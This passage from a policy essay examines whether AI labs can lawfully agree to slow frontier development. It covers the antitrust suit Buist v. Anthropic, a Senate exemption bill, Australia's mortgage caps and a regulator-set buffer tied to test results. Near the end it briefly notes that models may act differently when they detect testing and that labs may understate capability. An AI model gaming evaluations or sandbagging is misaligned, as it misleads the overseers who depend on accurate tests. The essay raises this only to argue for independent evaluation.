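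Without a statute or an exemption, OpenAI's proposal would be the easiest of these to challenge in court, because it relies on an agreement among competitors.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed the class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim the labs agreed to improve competing products more slowly and so made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

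The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver shows that the labs knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

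The argument about the waiver should worry careful companies because it could also apply to a lab that asks the Justice Department for a business review letter to find out whether its plan is legal. If a court treated that request as evidence of guilt, it would discourage labs from asking. Judges will probably give the request itself little weight, and going ahead without an answer looks worse than asking.

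The plaintiffs do not claim that the labs' safety fears are fake. They do not need to, since the engineers' society lost its case in 1978 without anyone showing that it was insincere. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Objecting to joint lobbying would have weakened their case, because the Supreme Court has protected it from antitrust liability since 1961.

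The case still has serious weaknesses. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and a company can praise an idea without committing to it. Amodei's essay looks more like a proposal than a deal because he wrote that some of the coordination would need government support. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs most, but labs that have been "working together" for weeks may have been discussing tests or standards. The evidence against Google is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI because it comes partly from a rival's executive.

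Harm will be just as hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued so soon after the essay that a slowdown had barely had time to affect anything they were paying for. To win damages, they would have to show that models improved more slowly than they would have otherwise, and nobody knows how fast that would have been.

Companies can still break the law by coordinating in public. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American printer of newspaper coupons, used a conference call with stock analysts to describe the terms on which it would stop competing with its only rival for customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and obtained a settlement in 2006, although it did not claim that the rival had accepted. Private plaintiffs cannot bring that kind of case.

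Levine (2026) wrote in a 3 October update to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the case was still at the complaint stage and that the court had certified no class. The first real test will be whether the judge lets the case proceed to the exchange of documents.

### What the law should do about a slowdown

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most preferred guidance to an exemption. Because the Chamber published quotations without names or numbers, the survey is better evidence of the experts' arguments than of how many accept each one.

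Those who think existing law is enough point out that it already lets labs discuss safety and slow down individually. One of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption because the big developers had shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred that government regulate AI in advance. Hanley and Rao, who call the labs' request a ruse, want to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. This position is convincing for tests and incident reports, but it leaves the labs with no lawful way to slow down together, and a less careful lab may overtake one that slows down alone.

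Felstead explains why careful drafting cannot solve the problem. Labs will trust a pause only if everyone commits to it, reports failures, allows checks and faces consequences for cheating. The same features would prove to a court that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge in court but would probably collapse. In 2023, for example, tens of thousands of people signed a public letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no lab did.

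He does see an argument that courts might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who took no part in any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would not want to spend years in court testing that argument.

Guidance would help companies discuss a slowdown more than it would help them carry one out. The agencies could say which safety discussions they consider harmless, but they cannot overrule the engineers' case or bind private plaintiffs. One expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily. That flexibility helps when technology moves quickly, but it also makes guidance a weak basis for a project that will last years.

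An article in Just Security makes the best case for an antitrust exemption. A lab that delays a model to check it loses ground to rivals that don't, so labs may all release too early even if they would all prefer to wait. Limiting early releases to trusted partners also works badly when labs do it separately, because a foreign competitor can copy whichever comparable model is easiest to access. The article argues that the safeguards in the Senate bill make abuse highly unlikely.

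The text of the U.S. Senate bill supports them only in part. Making labs prove their good faith in court is a demanding test of motive, but the other conditions are weak:

- After notifying the Justice Department of a joint delay, labs need not wait for approval.
- The notice stays secret, so customers and start-ups could not read it.
- The bill sets no time limit on a delay or on the exemption itself.
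- The clause that rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to information sharing and not to joint delays.

Suppose three worried labs agree to wait two years when three months would be enough. If their motives are honest, the bill protects them. The attorney general could still stop the delay by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks, but not by showing that it harms customers far more than necessary. Congress could fix this by requiring quick approval, a published summary and an expiry date. The Defense Production Act already attaches similar conditions to industry agreements.

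The remaining option is for government to set the limit. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It works only if officials make the decision themselves. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Berkeley's rent controls against a Sherman Act challenge because the city had imposed the ceiling itself, without any agreement among landlords. Six years earlier it had ruled against a California system in which wine producers set prices that wholesalers had to follow and the state enforced them without checking whether they were reasonable. If Congress let the labs choose their own limit and told an agency to enforce it, the result would resemble the wine system.

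A limit set by a safety regulator is better than an antitrust exemption that lets the labs agree on one themselves, because the regulator can judge the danger and be held accountable for the result. An exemption would take effect sooner only if Congress passed it sooner, and Congress has passed neither. A regulator's limit solves the legal problem, but the labs could still profit from it, as Australian banks did when their regulator limited mortgage lending.

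### Australia's lending caps

House prices and household debt were rising quickly in Australia in December 2014, when APRA, the prudential regulator, told banks that their lending to property investors should not grow much faster than 10 per cent a year. APRA described the figure as a benchmark, but banks mostly treated it as a cap. In March 2017, when nearly 40 per cent of the banks' existing mortgage lending was interest-only, it added that such loans should make up no more than 30 per cent of new mortgages. Borrowers on these loans repay none of the original sum for the first few years, so they owe more than other borrowers if prices fall.

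A bank can meet a limit on lending by turning customers away, demanding larger deposits or charging more. Australian banks did all three, but only charging more raised the income from each loan. In July 2015, ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank both raised their variable rates for investors by 0.27 percentage points within days of each other. In 2017, banks made similar increases to their rates on interest-only loans.

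Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, found that the 2017 limit on new interest-only loans had given banks an opportunity to synchronise their rate increases. The banks also raised rates on existing interest-only loans, which the limit did not cover. The ACCC put the extra revenue at about A$1.1 billion. Banks could reply that higher rates encouraged existing customers to start repaying their debts, which made the system safer. But the ACCC's finding suggests that competition did little to hold the increases down.

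The ACCC did not accuse the banks of agreeing on these increases. The banks had no need to agree, because the limit kept each of them from winning customers by lending more.

Taxpayers also funded part of the banks' extra profit, because Australian property investors deduct interest from their taxable income. The Productivity Commission estimated the taxpayers' share at up to half.

Other factors could also have raised rates in 2017, including a new government tax on the largest banks. To account for this, Nicholas Garvin, Alex Kearney and Corrine Rosé, economists at Australia's central bank, compared the mortgages that each limit targeted with banks' other mortgages before and after it took effect. A change in a bank's general costs should affect both groups, whereas the limits applied directly to only one. Their 2021 study estimated that the limits raised interest rates on the targeted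 loans by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, or A$500 to A$1,500 a year on a A$500,000 loan. Growth in the targeted lending fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Comparing investor rates with ordinary mortgage rates may overstate the increase that investors paid, because banks that lent less to investors competed harder for other borrowers, which could push ordinary rates down. Even so, the limits quickly reduced the kinds of lending that worried APRA, and they raised costs for borrowers.

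A percentage limit on growth also protects large firms. Under a 10 per cent limit, a bank with A$100 billion of investor loans can add A$10 billion in a year, while a newcomer with A$1 billion can add only A$100 million. The newcomer cannot catch up even if it offers better loans.

APRA began lifting the investor limit in 2018 and removed the interest-only limit in January 2019. Banks had charged investors and owner-occupiers much the same interest rates before 2015, but they kept charging investors more after the limits ended. A temporary limit may therefore change prices permanently.

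### Why firms may welcome a cap

An invented example shows how a cap can raise profits. Two rivals sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Without a cap, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other is making, and they settle at 33.3 units each.

| | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
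| No cap | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Cap of 25 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Cap of 15 | 15 | 70 | 1,050 | 450 |

Buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. If each firm is capped at 25 units, it sells less but earns 139 more, and the buyers' gain falls by 972. The two firms together then sell 50 units, the amount a monopolist would choose.

Without the cap, the firms would struggle to reach this result because each would be tempted to cheat on a private deal. If one sold 25 units, the other could earn 1,406 by selling 37.5. A regulator that enforces the cap removes this temptation and does the policing that cartels usually find hardest, at public expense.

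Now suppose each unit also does some damage to people who never buy it. A cap of 25 leaves society better off only if that damage is more than about 42 per unit. The firms' profits don't depend on the damage, so their support for a cap does not show that it is needed.

The labs' support for the cap of 25 does not show that they are lying either, which matters for Ferguson's suspicion of them, because an honest firm and a greedy one would both support it. A firm's attitude to a cap of 15 is more informative. Both firms would lose money under that cap, so one that asked for it anyway would have to care about something besides money. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small signal of this kind, because the company chose the delay and its rivals do not have to match it.

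If a third firm could enter without a cap, it would also sell 25 units, and the price would fall to 25. Each of the original firms would then earn 625, the same as it would earn with three firms and no cap. Incumbents therefore have a strong reason to want the rule to cover newcomers or to make entry expensive.

### Capability is different from output

OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's speed limits would restrict how capable models become, not how much labs sell. A lab that may not build a stronger model can still serve as many customers as it likes with the one it has, so, unlike the Australian banks, it has no need to raise prices to keep demand down. If several labs are stuck at the same level, prices could even fall, because their products would become more alike and customers could switch to the cheapest. A limit might also let labs serve customers with computing power they would otherwise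 have used for training.

Buyers would also lose because better models would arrive later, and that loss may be large if the models would have sped up medical research, as Amodei hopes. Labs could still gain through lower costs, since each spends heavily on training partly because the others do. An agreement to spend less could be as profitable as an agreement to charge more, which is one reason the Justice Department objected when carmakers agreed not to compete on smog controls.

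Who benefits from a limit depends on how it is set. If it is set at the leader's current level, the other labs can catch up. If every lab must slow its progress by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, so which version he means matters a good deal to his rivals.

Some limits on AI capability also limit output. A cap on computing power restricts both, since labs can use many of the same chips to train models and to run them. A rule that only selected partners may use a new model for the first few months restricts sales directly. Both measures would work more like Australia's lending caps, and a competition authority should look at them more closely.

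### Rules for a public limit

The safety regulator should set the limit and publish its reasons. Labs will have to supply much of the evidence because nobody else knows their models as well, but each lab should submit its evidence separately and, where security allows, publicly. If the regulator adopts a limit that the labs proposed together, it should explain why it rejected a looser one and a tighter one.

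The competition authority should review the limit before it takes effect. Australia's competition authority did its main work after the limit on one kind of mortgage was in place, and only because the government had asked it in May 2017 to check whether banks were passing a new tax on to borrowers. Beforehand, it could have asked the obvious question of what would happen to the price of those mortgages if every bank had to lend less. The equivalent question for AI is whether labs will have to ration anything. If the danger is urgent, the regulator could act first and receive the competition authority's opinion within 30 days.

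Labs should not need to exchange plans or prices to comply. Each can send its test results and training plans to the regulator, which tells the others only whether everyone is complying. This confidentiality matters for perplexity, the yardstick OpenAI suggested, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lab could use a rival's latest perplexity figure to estimate how strong the rival's next product will be, so only the regulator should see figures for unreleased models.

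A limit on AI development should leave new companies room to grow. The regulator should therefore set a capability level that no model may pass without safeguards, rather than limit how fast each company may improve. A small developer well below that level could keep improving at full speed, and only those near the frontier would have to slow down. The weakness of this rule is that it shrinks the lead careful companies have over less careful ones, so the safeguards must apply to every company that reaches the level.

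The competition authority should start recording labs' prices before the limit takes effect, so that it has a baseline for comparison. Subscription prices are not enough, because a lab can raise its effective price by allowing less usage for the same money. The authority should also track usage limits, discounts for large customers and each lab's spending on training.

An authority that limits the pace of AI development should publish averages across labs after a delay and keep each lab's figures confidential. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year average prices had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because each firm could now see and match its rivals' discounts.

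Finally, every limit should expire. Six months would be reasonable because the industry changes so quickly, and the regulator should need new evidence of danger to renew a limit. Without an expiry date, the firms that profit from a limit will argue for keeping it, and the customers who pay higher prices because of it may never notice. After a limit ends, the competition authority should keep watching prices for a while, since the gap between investors' and homeowners' mortgage rates in Australia outlasted the rules that created it.

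### Buffers that tighten with risk

Bank regulators have another tool that slows risky growth without setting a quantity. Since the 2008 crisis, international rules have let each country require its banks to hold extra capital when lending is growing dangerously fast. This is the countercyclical buffer. Its starting point is a simple formula. Officials compare the ratio of private credit to national income with its long-term trend. If the ratio is 2 percentage points or less above trend, the buffer is zero. If it is 10 points or more above, the buffer is 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and in between it rises in a straight line:

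buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent. Officials can depart from the formula, and many do. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase but can cut the buffer at once, as Britain did in March 2020 when it lowered the rate from 1 per cent to zero.

A bank facing a higher capital buffer can still lend as much as it likes if it raises the capital, though it may pass the cost on to borrowers. A bank that can raise capital cheaply still has a reason to undercut the others. A lending cap removes that reason by stopping the bank from serving the customers it would win.

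An AI version could tie the required safeguards to what outside testers find in each lab's own model. For illustration, a model that shows no new dangerous ability might need two weeks of testing before release. One that gets partway through a serious cyberattack might need two months and stronger security. One that completes the attack would wait until its safeguards stopped the same attack. The legal advantage of a buffer set by a regulator is that each lab would wait because of its own results and would need no agreement with anyone. By contrast, one of the pause schemes that Felstead analyses makes every lab stop similar work when any lab's model fails a test, so one company's failure restricts another's output.

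| | Flat cap | Buffer tied to test results |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Every lab near the limit, at the same time | Labs whose own models test as dangerous |
| How a lab can speed up | It can't, until the regulator changes the cap | By building better safeguards |
| Risk to competition | Labs may stop undercutting one another | Costly tests may burden small developers |
| Main weakness | It may last too long or sit at the wrong level | It is only as good as the tests |

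The buffer should cover a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release. Amodei's main fear is that AI will speed up its own development, and that happens inside the lab before release. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A regulator could make this a general rule, with a longer wait for models that prove better at such research.

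The comparison with banking is weakest on measurement. Even with decades of credit statistics, economists still argue about how well the credit gap predicts crises. Tests of dangerous abilities are new, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A lab could also have a commercial reason to make its model look less capable than it is. Outside evaluators should therefore run the tests, and any result they do not trust should count as a dangerous one.

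If several labs' models share a danger that nobody can yet measure, a buffer will not respond in time. A short-term flat cap would then be justified, with the competition authority monitoring it from the first day.
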